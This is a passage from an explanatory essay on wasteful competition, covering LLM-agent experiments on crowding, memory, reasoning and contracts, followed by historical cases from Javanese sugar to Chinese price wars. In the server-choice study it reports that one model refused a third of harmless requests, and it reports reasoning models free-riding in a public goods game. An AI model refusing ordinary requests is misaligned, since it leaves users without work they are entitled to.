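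A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in most models of AI races a disaster hurts everyone. A shared danger might make people more careful, or it might make restraint seem pointless if their rival is reckless.

The laboratory figure of 72% is not an estimate of how much firms or states overspend. A firm deciding whether to spend billions has analysts, a board and time to think, so it may make fewer simple mistakes than a participant in a twenty-minute game for a few pounds. A firm that overspends for long enough also goes bankrupt. But its executives may care about winning even more than the participants did, since their careers can depend on it. Governments also have to answer to voters, allies and armed forces.

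The language-model results are more directly relevant to companies that use such models to bid or negotiate. They suggest that the choice of model, and a sentence or two in its instructions, can matter more than the level of risk. But all the players in these races had the same moves available, so the results don't show what happens when one agent is more capable than another. Other experiments with AI agents have tested this.

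## Experiments that give AI agents more ability

Researchers can give every AI agent in a group a longer memory, better information or more room to reason, and then measure the group's overall result. The agents are language models playing a game. More ability often made the group's result worse, though in some cases this was because the agents made mistakes.

### Seven agents and too few places

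In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete repeatedly for one to six places, such as charging points for electric cars. In each round, every agent either tries for a place or holds back. If there are enough places for all who try, each of them gains a point and each of the others loses one. If too many try, the system overloads, and those who tried lose a point while those who held back gain one.

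Each agent runs a small language model that predicts how many agents will try next, based on how many tried in recent rounds. A separate program turns this prediction into a probability that there will be enough places. "Followers" tend to try when that probability is high, and "anti-followers" do the opposite. Johnson compared five kinds of group. In the simplest, each agent tries with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. The more sophisticated groups combine different language models with agents that adjust how closely they follow the predictions. The most sophisticated group also sorts agents with similar habits into "tribes".

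The results depended on the capacity-to-population ratio, the number of places divided by the number of agents. The two most sophisticated groups almost never overloaded the system when this ratio was well above one half, but they overloaded it more often than the simplest group did when it was below one half. With a single place, the group with tribes overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, compared with the 26% expected for the simplest group from its fixed probabilities.

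Overloads happen because agents with similar habits act together. If every agent tries half the time, the variance of the number who try is proportional to the sum of the squared sizes of the groups that act together. That sum is 7 for seven independent agents, 49 for one group of seven, and 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 for the two tribes of three and one loner that usually formed. A tribe of three fits into four places but not into two. Tribes are still better than one large group when places are scarce. In a test with 15 agents, adding tribes cut the overload rate by 12 percentage points when there were six places, but raised it by 9 points when there were ten.

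Some agents did well even as the system failed. When there was only one place, followers in the group with tribes won 84.2% of the time. But an agent can win by taking a place only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload, so at least about nine tenths of the followers' wins came from holding back while others overloaded the system.

The comparison also favours the simplest group, because its agents' probabilities are based on the number of places, which the other agents never learn. The overload rate does not count empty places. When there was plenty of room, only three or four agents in the group with tribes typically tried, so some places went unused.

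The models are tiny, with 124 to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They only predict a number, while the surrounding program makes the choices and forms the tribes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that can think about capacity for themselves. Johnson answers that cars and medical devices will run small models like these without an internet connection, and reports that larger commercial models did even worse in a companion experiment.

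### Good news that everyone acts on

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* that current models can also crowd a shared resource. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline and chose between two servers. Server A had failed but recovered, and could now handle six jobs per round, while server B could handle two. The status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as unavailable.

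An agent first had to discover that A had recovered. In a controlled test, two models never tried A in 1,152 decisions when their instructions didn't explain that it might recover. When given a 69-word explanation and a more detailed status report, Claude Haiku 5.5 tried A 99% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 58%.

The researchers then gave the agents a record of a successful job on A. With one round to go, nine jobs were left and the servers could finish eight between them. If all nine agents chose A, it would finish six and B would sit idle. An agent whose eight rivals all chose A would have a two-in-three chance of success there and would be certain of success at B, so this is not a social dilemma. But the agents had identical instructions and couldn't see one another's choices, so they tended to give the same answer. Agents choosing independently could still finish 7.4 jobs on average if each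 picked A with a probability of 74%.

| Average jobs finished, out of a possible 8 | No record of success | Record shared | Record shared, plus a different random number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.1 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.9 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.3 | 6.0 | About 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 | About 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 |

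Correct information clearly helped only Sol in these runs. It had helped Luna and Haiku in an earlier batch, where fewer of their agents tried A without the record. After sharing, four of the models sent nearly every job to A, while Gemini sent too many to B. Reasoning alone didn't solve the problem, since Sol and Opus both reasoned before answering. Telling Haiku's agents that nine of them were left didn't solve it either.

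The random numbers came with no instructions, yet they helped Sol and Gemini. To find out why, Ezaki and colleagues compared groups whose members all had the same number with groups whose members had different ones, using the same set of numbers overall. Sol finished 5.1 jobs with shared numbers and 7.3 with different ones, although it chose A about equally often in both cases. The benefit came from giving agents a reason to behave differently from one another. (Opus refused a third of the requests that included a number, which lowered its score.)

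Crowding did harm only when too many agents tried to get the same thing, as in Johnson's experiment. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with one more round to go, the Luna and Haiku agents lost nothing by all choosing A. When the researchers cut A's capacity to three, sharing the record lowered the Luna agents' result from 4.7 jobs to 3.8.

### Longer memories

Memory ought to help agents that meet repeatedly, since they can reward good behaviour only if they remember it. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models and four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows and is then shared equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus. In the trust game, one player invests and the other decides whether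 to share the returns. Copies of the same model played for up to 500 rounds and saw between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds.

With no memory, the models mostly failed to cooperate. Seeing the last two rounds usually increased cooperation a great deal, but longer memories then reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. These declines varied widely in size. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80, while Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game fell only from 38% to 35%.

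A longer memory also makes the prompt longer, which might confuse a model regardless of what the prompt contains. To check for this, the researchers kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced all but the last two with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The table shows how often the models then cooperated in the trust game.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
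|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 45% |

So the content of the history matters a great deal. A likely explanation is that one bad move provokes another, and agents with a long memory can still see both many rounds later, which makes forgiveness harder.

In another test, an agent with a memory of 80 rounds played the trust game against one with a memory of two. The agent with the longer memory cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points less often than its partner in all five models tested. But mixing memory lengths didn't always hurt the group. In the public goods game, groups of Llama-4-Scout agents with mixed memories cooperated about 90% of the time, compared with 83% when all had short memories and 46% when all had long ones.

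Ten pairings of model and game stayed cooperative as memory grew. They were five of the seven models in the prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the public goods game, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout in the traveller's dilemma, and Qwen in the trust game. No model stayed cooperative in every game. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully in three games, but its cooperation fell from 51% to 7% in the trust game, and Qwen's fell from 89% to 8% in the traveller's dilemma. The cutoff for counting a pairing as "immune" was 95% cooperation at every memory length, although Qwen dipped to 90% in one of its "immune" games.

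In the ten cooperative pairings, the models' written reasoning contained more words about the future, such as "long-term" and "reputation", and fewer about risk and past patterns. To test whether this way of thinking caused the cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation rose to between 96% and 100% in all four games, and in the traveller's dilemma it rose from 17% to 96%. But 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Its improvement in games with different rules and labels suggests that it learned more than to repeat one answer.

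Removing the written reasoning often increased cooperation too. With 80 rounds of memory, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game when it answered without reasoning first. But in the public goods game, Gemma cooperated 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

### Reasoning and free-riding

An earlier experiment had suggested that reasoning could harm cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with models trained to work through a problem before answering. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens and could put some of them into its group's pot. The pot grew by 60%, and the group's members then shared it equally.

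If all seven agents are in one group, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it puts in the pot, so it does better by keeping the token. But if everyone contributes all 20 tokens, each gets back 32. Each round, agents could also choose to join a group whose members could spend extra tokens to reward or punish one another.

The four ordinary models had no free riders, meaning agents that contributed five tokens or fewer. Among them, Llama-3.3-70B contributed the most, an average of 18.7 tokens. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4, and 69% of its choices counted as free-riding. Its responses often included the argument that keeping its tokens would maximise its own payoff. This is true for a single agent, but it left the group poorer. The o1-mini agents earned 39.8 tokens per round, while the Llama agents earned 46.8.

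More reasoning didn't always mean smaller contributions, though. As o3-mini's reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, but its earnings fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0. At high effort, it earned less than the 40 tokens each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Punishment became more common relative to rewards as effort rose, and each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the victim. The high-effort results come from a single run.

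These models were trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them. They are also old. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models that answer without reasoning can be just as selfish, at least when instructed to maximise their own points.

### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* covers the same four types of social dilemma as *The Memory Curse*, but the models play against one another as well as against copies of themselves. When the models played a game only once, five of the six nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

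Tewolde and colleagues then added one of several mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners each round but can see how a new partner behaved before. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. Its plan is public, and can depend on who else has used it.
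- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a plan and the group voted on which to use. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens when users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch |
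|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller history | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, simple history | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, other agents exploit the few cooperative ones, and users switch away from them until none are left. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperate well earn the most, so users switch to them and the agents achieve nearly all of the possible gain.

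Reputation did poorly even though it gave agents more information. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history yet. The fuller history seems to have made results slightly worse, but they varied so much between games that the difference may not mean much.

The 99% result for repetition is impressive because it needs no outside enforcement, but it comes from games with two or three players that lasted five rounds on average. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for 20-round games, instructing them to be either selfish or public-spirited. Simulated users then copied others who were earning more. In groups of four, the agents ended with 57% to 91% of the possible range of total payoffs, depending on the game. In groups of 64,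 selfish strategies took over and the agents ended with only 4% to 23%. The agents had no contracts or mediators.

### Why a binding agreement differs from a skill

A longer memory or a better forecast helps an agent choose, but it doesn't change what each choice pays. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns an agent one point more than cooperating whatever the other agent does, so in a single meeting a more skilful agent has no selfish reason to cooperate. Now suppose both agents sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that cooperator 2 points. The first agent's payoffs then change as follows:

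| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, no contract** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect, no contract** | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate, with contract** | 2 | 2 |
| **Defect, with contract** | 1 | 1 |

With the contract, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cooperate, and neither has to pay. The landowner's bond reassured her partner in the same way.

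A mediator can achieve this without payments. Suppose it cooperates on behalf of both agents if both use it, but defects on behalf of an agent that uses it alone. An agent that uses the mediator can't be exploited. If both agents use it, each gets 2, and an agent that stopped using it and defected would get only 1.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an existing equilibrium, contracts or mediation can each make the payoffs of that outcome an equilibrium too. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can do the same if players are likely enough to play again. But the old equilibrium, in which everyone refuses the contract and defects, may remain, so the agents still have to find a good agreement and accept it.

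They were fairly good at this. In most cases, at least one proposal won the approval of every agent, and one good proposal is enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, contracts removed any selfish reason to free-ride in 94% of cases. In the trust game, most models managed this only 50% to 67% of the time. The two weakest models often failed to use mediators that would have helped them.

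Agreement by both sides also matters. *CoopEval* cites theoretical work showing that players in a prisoner's dilemma may still fail to cooperate if each can only promise payments on its own. This fits the earlier result that giving everyone the power to commit doesn't necessarily help.

Skill can still affect how agents divide the gains. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. A player can earn more than 100% because contracts move points between players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice. This bargaining skill is contest capability, even though the contract itself makes the group richer.

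The software in these games also enforced every agreement perfectly and at no cost. Companies could probably come close to this with escrow accounts or courts, but rival governments would find it much harder. An agreement that is good for the agents may also be bad for everyone else. For instance, two sellers' agents could use the same kind of contract to punish whichever cut its prices first, and their customers would pay higher prices as a result.

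## Farming, trading, mining and Chinese industry: observed cases

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't set the payoffs, and several things usually change at once. To show that a real competition used up its participants' efforts, a researcher has to establish that effort rose, find out what the participants got for it, and decide whose gains to count. Economists have done this much better for the London stock market than historians have for colonial Java.

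### Rice and sugar in Java

Geertz's *Agricultural Involution* made the word "involution" famous, but its account of Java hasn't held up well. From 1830, the Dutch colonial government made Javanese villages grow export crops such as sugar cane, which alternated with rice on the same irrigated fields. Geertz argued that more cane meant better irrigation, so the land could feed more people, who then supplied more labour for the cane. In his account, villagers therefore worked ever harder for a meagre living, which he called involution.

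Geertz's main numerical evidence was a colonial agricultural atlas from 1926, in which sugar, irrigated rice and dense population tended to occur in the same places. The atlas covers a single point in time, almost a century after the forced planting began, and Geertz described his method as doing history backwards.

In *Clifford Geertz, 1926-2006*, Elson (2007) recalls how he came to disagree with Geertz. As a student in the 1970s, he read Dutch archives on Pasuruan, which had the most consistently heavy sugar planting in Java and was where Geertz's mechanism should have been strongest. He found no strong evidence that areas with more sugar grew rice more productively or carefully, and significant evidence that cane interfered with rice. Other historians showed that the system had brought a lot of money into the villages, that some peasants became much better off than others, and that many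 people found work outside farming. These findings are hard to reconcile with Geertz's account of villagers sharing the same poverty.

Geertz replied in 1984 that his critics had ignored culture, and asked why the rural elite weren't rich if they had been such good capitalists. Elson thinks Geertz took little notice of the historical detail in his reply. *Agricultural Involution* still has some defenders. *Rice, sugar, and livestock in Java, 1820-1940* (2015) calls it a travesty of Java's history but credits it with drawing attention to a possible link between population growth and the amount of labour that wet rice can absorb.

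Forced sugar growing may also have had lasting benefits. Dell and Olken (2017), in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, compared villages on either side of the boundaries of the areas that supplied each sugar factory. The villages that had to grow cane have more schools and better-educated people, both historically and today. The comparison doesn't measure what a day's work in the rice fields produced, or whether the villagers of 1850 were better off. Even if Geertz had been right about the rice, the villagers weren't competing for a prize, so Java would be a case of involution only in the older sense of the word.

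### Cotton in the Yangzi delta

The evidence for the Yangzi delta, the region around Shanghai, is better. The average farm there shrank from about 20 mu in 1400 to 7.5 mu in 1800 (a mu is roughly a sixth of an acre). Many families responded by growing cotton instead of rice, then spinning and weaving it at home. *Revisiting “the Great Divergence”* (Huang, 2023) gives figures for the labour this took and the value of the output. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

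| Use of one mu | Days of work | Value of output (rice = 1) | Value per day (rice = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Mulberries and silk thread | About 90 | 3 to 4 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Cotton, yarn and cloth | 160 to 180 | 3 to 4 | 0.17 to 0.25 |

A family that switched a field from rice to cotton produced three or four times as much from it, but each day of work brought in much less. The switch still made sense for a family with too little land to keep everyone busy growing rice. Women, children and old people did much of the extra work, and they had few other ways to earn money.

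Farms competed for land. Those that hired workers had to pay wages, so they couldn't match families whose labour cost almost nothing, and they gradually disappeared. The price of cotton land rose to as much as three or four times that of rice land. If competition caused this rise, much of the added output probably went to landowners, and a tenant family could work many more days a year and keep little of what they produced.

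The figures for value per day are rough. Huang gives more detail on cloth in his 2003 article *Further Thoughts on Eighteenth-Century Britain and China*. A bolt took seven days to make, including four days of spinning, which paid a third to a half as much as farming, and one day of weaving, which paid about the same as farming. He reports that his main opponent, the historian Kenneth Pomeranz, put the overall return to cotton work at a third to a half of the return to grain, after counting a child's work as less than an adult's.

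The two agree that cotton paid less per day than rice, but disagree about whether this made the delta different from England. Pomeranz's *The Great Divergence* (2000) argued that the delta was about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until around 1800. In its account, the delta and England both faced growing pressure on their land, and England escaped largely because it had accessible coal and could import food and fibres from the Americas. On this view, involution was the usual outcome for a crowded, commercial farming region, and England is the exception that needs explaining.

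Huang answers that England was already developing differently. Its farms were around a hundred times larger, they combined crops with livestock, and output per worker rose by at least three quarters during the eighteenth century. He also found that Pomeranz had counted weaving as three of the seven days needed to make a bolt of cloth, when it took only one. Pomeranz corrected this in a later edition, writing in the preface that it was a genuine error but made no difference to the argument. According to Huang, Pomeranz also replied that home textile work paid less than farming almost everywhere before industrialization, but Pomeranz's own figures for England in the mid-eighteenth century show textile wages above farm wages.

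Newer estimates of income per person have moved the two sides a little closer. They suggest that the delta was roughly level with the Netherlands and slightly ahead of Britain in 1700, but fell behind both over the next century. Pomeranz provisionally accepts this, which puts the split earlier than he first thought. He adds that the two European countries hardly grew in those decades. They pulled ahead because China's population boom lowered its income per person, which is roughly what one would expect if each extra worker added less.

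Historians still disagree about how to count the family's work. The economic historian Li Bozhong concluded that farm labour in part of the delta was more productive than in Holland. Huang objects that Li reached this result by classifying spinning and silk reeling as manufacturing, which leaves only the better-paid work in the figure for farming. Ma (2021), in *“Involution” or Seasonality*, offers another, seasonal explanation of the pattern. If a family spins mainly when the fields need little work, spinning may be reasonable even at a low return per day, because the time would otherwise earn nothing.

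Chinese farmers who can find better-paid work off the farm now hire machines to plough, plant and harvest. Huang reports that a mu of rice now often takes five or six days of work instead of ten.

### Racing to trade first

Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell a share for £10.00, and news from another market makes the share worth £10.01. Other firms rush to buy at the old price while the seller rushes to cancel the offer. Everyone has the same news, so whoever is fastest gets the penny. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

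Traders measured their speed in thousandths of a second around 2010, and in millionths and even billionths by 2021. They had paid for microwave links between cities, undersea cables, specialised hardware and space next to the exchanges' computers.

Ordinary trading records omit failed attempts to buy or cancel, so they show only who won a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which include the failures. They studied about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, covering 350 of Britain's largest listed companies. They counted a race when at least two traders tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The table gives their main results.

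| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races in the shares of a top-100 company | 537 a day, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume in top-100 companies | 22% |
| Value of an average race | About £2 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |

The margins are so small that in about 4% of races the winning message reached the exchange after the losing one, and won because of random delays inside the exchange's system.

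Firms that post offers have to charge a little more to cover their losses in these races, so everyone who trades bears the cost, which is about £5 for every £100,000 of shares traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. For that estimate, the researchers assume that other exchanges resemble London in 2015, and they leave out bonds, currencies and other assets.

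The $5 billion is the size of the prize, not the amount firms spend to win it. If contest theory is a good guide, rivals spend much of the prize's value on speed, but a handful of firms win most of the races and may keep a good part of it as profit.

Faster trading was a productive capability when computers replaced people on trading floors, as the cost of buying and selling shares fell, mostly in the 1990s and early 2000s. But being ten millionths of a second faster than another computer seems to be almost purely a contest capability, since the price reaches its new level at practically the same time whichever computer wins.

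People disagree about how much latency arbitrage matters. The journalist Michael Lewis called the market rigged, while a lobbyist for high-speed traders called widespread latency arbitrage a myth. Aquilina and colleagues see some truth in both views. An ordinary saver would barely notice the cost, but eliminating latency arbitrage would make trading about 17% cheaper for investors, which is a lot of money for a large pension fund.

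One way to remove it is the frequent batch auction, which Budish and two other economists proposed in 2015. Exchanges now process messages one at a time, so even if a thousand arrive together, one has to be first. In a batch auction, the exchange collects all the orders that arrive within a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and matches them together at a single price.

In the example, the seller would usually have time to cancel before the interval ended. If the seller were too slow, the firms trying to buy at £10.00 would have to outbid one another, which would push the price to about £10.01, and the seller would keep the penny. Being ten millionths of a second faster would help only if the news arrived just before the cut-off, which would happen about one time in 10,000. Firms would have little reason to pay for such a small lead.

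Traders would wait a fraction of a second longer, which hardly matters to someone investing for a pension. The larger obstacle is probably that the firms that profit from speed have good reason to defend the present system.

### Computing power in Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is nearly a pure version of Tullock's lottery. Miners run computers that make random guesses at a numerical puzzle. The first to find an answer adds the next block of payments to Bitcoin's public record and receives new coins, plus fees from the people paying. A miner with 10% of the total computing power wins about 10% of the blocks.

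The software aims for one block every ten minutes. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks, it adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks / time actually taken).

Suppose all miners double their computing power at the start of such a period. Blocks now arrive every five minutes, so the 2,016 blocks take one week. The software then doubles the difficulty, and the gap between blocks returns to ten minutes. The miners have received a week's worth of coins early, but the total number of coins that will ever exist is fixed, so they gain nothing in the long run. (A single adjustment can't change the difficulty by more than a factor of four, so a larger jump in computing power takes several rounds to absorb.)

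Analysts can infer the network's computing power from the difficulty and the time between blocks, though nobody observes it directly. It grew from about one billion billion guesses a second in early 2016 to roughly a thousand times that in autumn 2025. Miners were still producing about 144 blocks a day, but the number of new coins had fallen from about 3,600 a day to 450 because the reward for a block halves roughly every four years.

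Miners kept adding machines because each coin had become far more valuable. The new coins issued each day were worth about $1.5 million in early 2016 and around $50 million in autumn 2025. Their value grew about thirtyfold, while computing power grew a thousandfold. Much of the difference came from better machines, which, like the lobbying firms' tool, gave no lasting advantage once everyone had them.

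The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated in 2025 that Bitcoin mining used about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or around 0.5% of the world's consumption. It based the estimate on a survey of companies that ran almost half of the network.

Supporters of Bitcoin reply that the electricity makes the network secure. Someone with more than half of the computing power could pay for goods, wait for delivery and then rewrite the record to erase the payment. The more the honest miners spend, the more an attacker has to spend to overtake them. If so, users benefit from the miners' spending, much as patients benefited from the two drug companies' race for a patent.

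This reply is fair for spending but weaker for computing power. If new machines make every guess half as expensive, miners can make twice as many guesses for the same money, but so can an attacker, and an attack costs the same as before. Budish, one of the three economists who studied the London races, has also argued that this security is expensive because miners have to receive large payments all the time to deter an attack that would need to succeed only once.

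Other designs use far less power. In 2022, Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, replaced mining with a system where participants put up a deposit and lose some of it if they cheat. Its electricity use fell by more than 99%. Many Bitcoin users think such systems give too much influence to those who already own the most coins, so they may think Bitcoin's electricity use is worth the money.

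### Price wars in solar panels and electric cars

Chinese officials now use "involution" mainly for price wars between manufacturers. *What's New about Involution?* (Pettis, 2025) traces the recent price wars to the end of China's property boom in 2021 and 2022. Property investment fell sharply, and the government wanted to keep the economy growing, so money moved into factories instead. Much of it went to solar panels, batteries and electric cars, whether or not anyone expected to sell more of them.

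Local governments made the problem worse. Real estate had supplied about 40% of their revenue, and their superiors still judged them by growth. They therefore offered land, loans and subsidies to manufacturers, often in the same few industries as their neighbours. President Xi Jinping complained in 2025 that every province seemed to propose the same projects, namely AI, computing power and new-energy cars. (Chinese AI developers have fought price wars of their own.)

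In *China's Economic Involution*, Ling Chen describes a county in Shandong province where a government-owned company lent more than a billion yuan to Levdeo, an electric car maker. When the county later withdrew its support, Levdeo's owner accused the local party secretary of forcing the firm to report output of 7 billion yuan when the true figure was 2.5 billion. The firm went bankrupt.

Meanwhile, households were saving more and buying less because falling house prices had made them feel poorer. Factories therefore had to compete for a market that was growing more slowly than their capacity.

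Solar power shows the result most clearly. By 2025, Chinese firms could make roughly twice as much polysilicon, the main raw material for solar panels, as the world wanted. They were using less than 40% of their capacity, and the largest manufacturers had cut wages and laid off nearly a third of their workers. Many firms were selling panels for less than they cost to make.

Selling at a loss can make sense for a while. Suppose a panel costs $60 in materials and labour, plus $40 for its share of a factory the firm has already built. At a price of $70, the firm loses $30, but it would lose $40 if it stopped production, because it has to pay for the factory either way. Every firm with spare capacity is in this position, so the price can fall almost to $60 before anyone wants to stop. Pettis reports that prices in many cases fell even below the cost of materials and labour. Firms were desperate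 to clear their stocks, and local governments helped keep them in business.

The car industry is doing better, since sales are still rising and exports of electric cars doubled in 2025. But Ling Chen reports that Chinese car makers' profit margin fell from 7.8% in 2017 to 4.3% in 2024. About 400 electric-car companies closed between 2018 and 2025, leaving about 100.

Some surviving carmakers shifted the cost to others. BYD, the largest, paid suppliers with promissory notes that could take 270 days to turn into cash, and other carmakers copied it. Several companies registered new cars as sold and then offered them as used cars with no mileage, which raised their sales figures and got around pricing rules.

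Food delivery had a similar price war with much less government involvement. Alibaba and JD, two online retailers, challenged the market leader, Meituan, and the price war cost Alibaba about $22 billion. So government subsidies aren't necessary for a price war. But Ling Chen thinks this one was easier to contain because regulators had to deal with only a few companies.

### The campaign against involution

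China's leaders began to criticise "involution-style" competition officially in 2024, and since then the government has tried several measures:

- In June 2025, the legislature revised the law against unfair competition.
- A government rule that took effect in 2025 requires large companies to pay small suppliers on time.
- Polysilicon makers and regulators discussed a fund of 50 billion yuan to buy and close about a third of the industry's capacity. Polysilicon prices rose by nearly 70% in July 2025 as the plans emerged.
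- In September 2026, two government agencies set out how to work out whether a manufacturer is selling below cost, as Yu (2026) reported in *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars*.

The last measure fills a gap in Chinese law, which already banned dumping goods below cost but didn't explain how to calculate that cost. According to Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026), regulators should normally use the firm's own cost of making the product. If they can't calculate it, they can use the industry average and allow prices somewhat below that. Using a firm's own cost lets an efficient firm keep undercutting its rivals, while using the average could punish it for being efficient. Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026) reports that the market regulator promised cost investigations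 and price inspections later that month.

Voluntary promises had already failed. In 2023, car makers pledged not to disrupt the market with abnormal prices, but took the pledge less seriously as competition grew.

The results so far are mixed. China's producer prices, the prices that factories charge, had been falling since October 2022, but in November 2026 they were 5.3% higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's PPI rises 5.3 pct in November* (2026). But oil and metals have driven much of the recent movement in the index, and prices of consumer goods were still 0.4% lower than a year before. The best evidence for the campaign comes from a few industries such as non-metallic minerals, where prices had risen for three months and the statistics bureau partly credited capacity adjustments.

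The evidence from the car industry is also unclear. Gasgoo's *China's Auto Manufacturing Prices End Three-Month Month-on-Month Decline* (2026) reports that the industry's factory prices stopped falling after three months of decline. But *China unter Druck* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, describes November business surveys that show falling selling prices, weak orders and a fiercer price war in industry generally, with only the AI sector holding steady. An official involved in the new cost rules said in September that the campaign was working but that irrational competition remained prominent in some industries.

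Pettis doubts that such measures can solve the problem. If the government closes polysilicon plants but still wants the same growth, it must encourage investment elsewhere, and the excess capacity will reappear in batteries, ships or steel. He thinks the only lasting solutions are for households to receive and spend more of the country's income, or for the country to accept slower growth. Ling Chen points to a similar contradiction. The government wants the price war in cars to end, but it decided to keep subsidising car purchases in 2026. Neither expects local officials to hold back while their careers depend on growth targets.

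### Whose loss, and whose gain?

A producer's loss isn't necessarily a loss to society. Suppose a car costs 95,000 yuan to make and is worth 120,000 to its buyer. At a price of 100,000, the maker gains 5,000 and the buyer 20,000. If a price war cuts the price to 90,000, the maker loses 5,000 and the buyer gains 30,000. The total gain is 25,000 either way, so the price war only moves 10,000 yuan from the maker to the buyer.

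The same competition also gave firms a strong reason to improve products and cut costs. Pettis, although critical of China's growth model, says it has produced rapid technological progress. Cheap solar panels and electric cars have helped people outside China as well to use less coal and oil.

But some of the losses are real waste. If the price of 90,000 yuan attracts a buyer who values the car at only 92,000, and the car took 95,000 yuan of resources to make, society loses 3,000 yuan. A solar factory that stands mostly idle cost just as much to build as a busy one. These losses come from building too much, and low prices are mainly a result of that.

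The people who gain may also differ from those who pay. A foreign buyer benefits from a cheap Chinese solar panel, while Chinese households help to pay for it through subsidies, lower wages and low interest on their savings. Suppliers who wait nine months for their money are in effect giving the car makers an interest-free loan. The low prices may not last. Ling Chen thinks the largest car makers hope to drive out their rivals and then charge more.

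How the campaign raises prices therefore matters. Closing a factory that would otherwise lose money saves the labour and materials it would have used. A minimum price that keeps every factory open would mostly take money back from buyers, and might encourage firms to build more factories.

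## AI developers since 2025: what greater capability has bought

Chinese price wars helped buyers at the manufacturers' expense. AI has had a similarly mixed effect on theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can and can't do efficiently. In 2026 AI settled some of the field's best-known open questions but also made it harder for researchers to stand out.

### Theorems and conference places

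Many practical problems seem too hard to solve exactly, so programmers accept approximate answers. One example is splitting a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible. The 2002 Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many such problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is NP-hard, meaning a fast method is very unlikely to exist.

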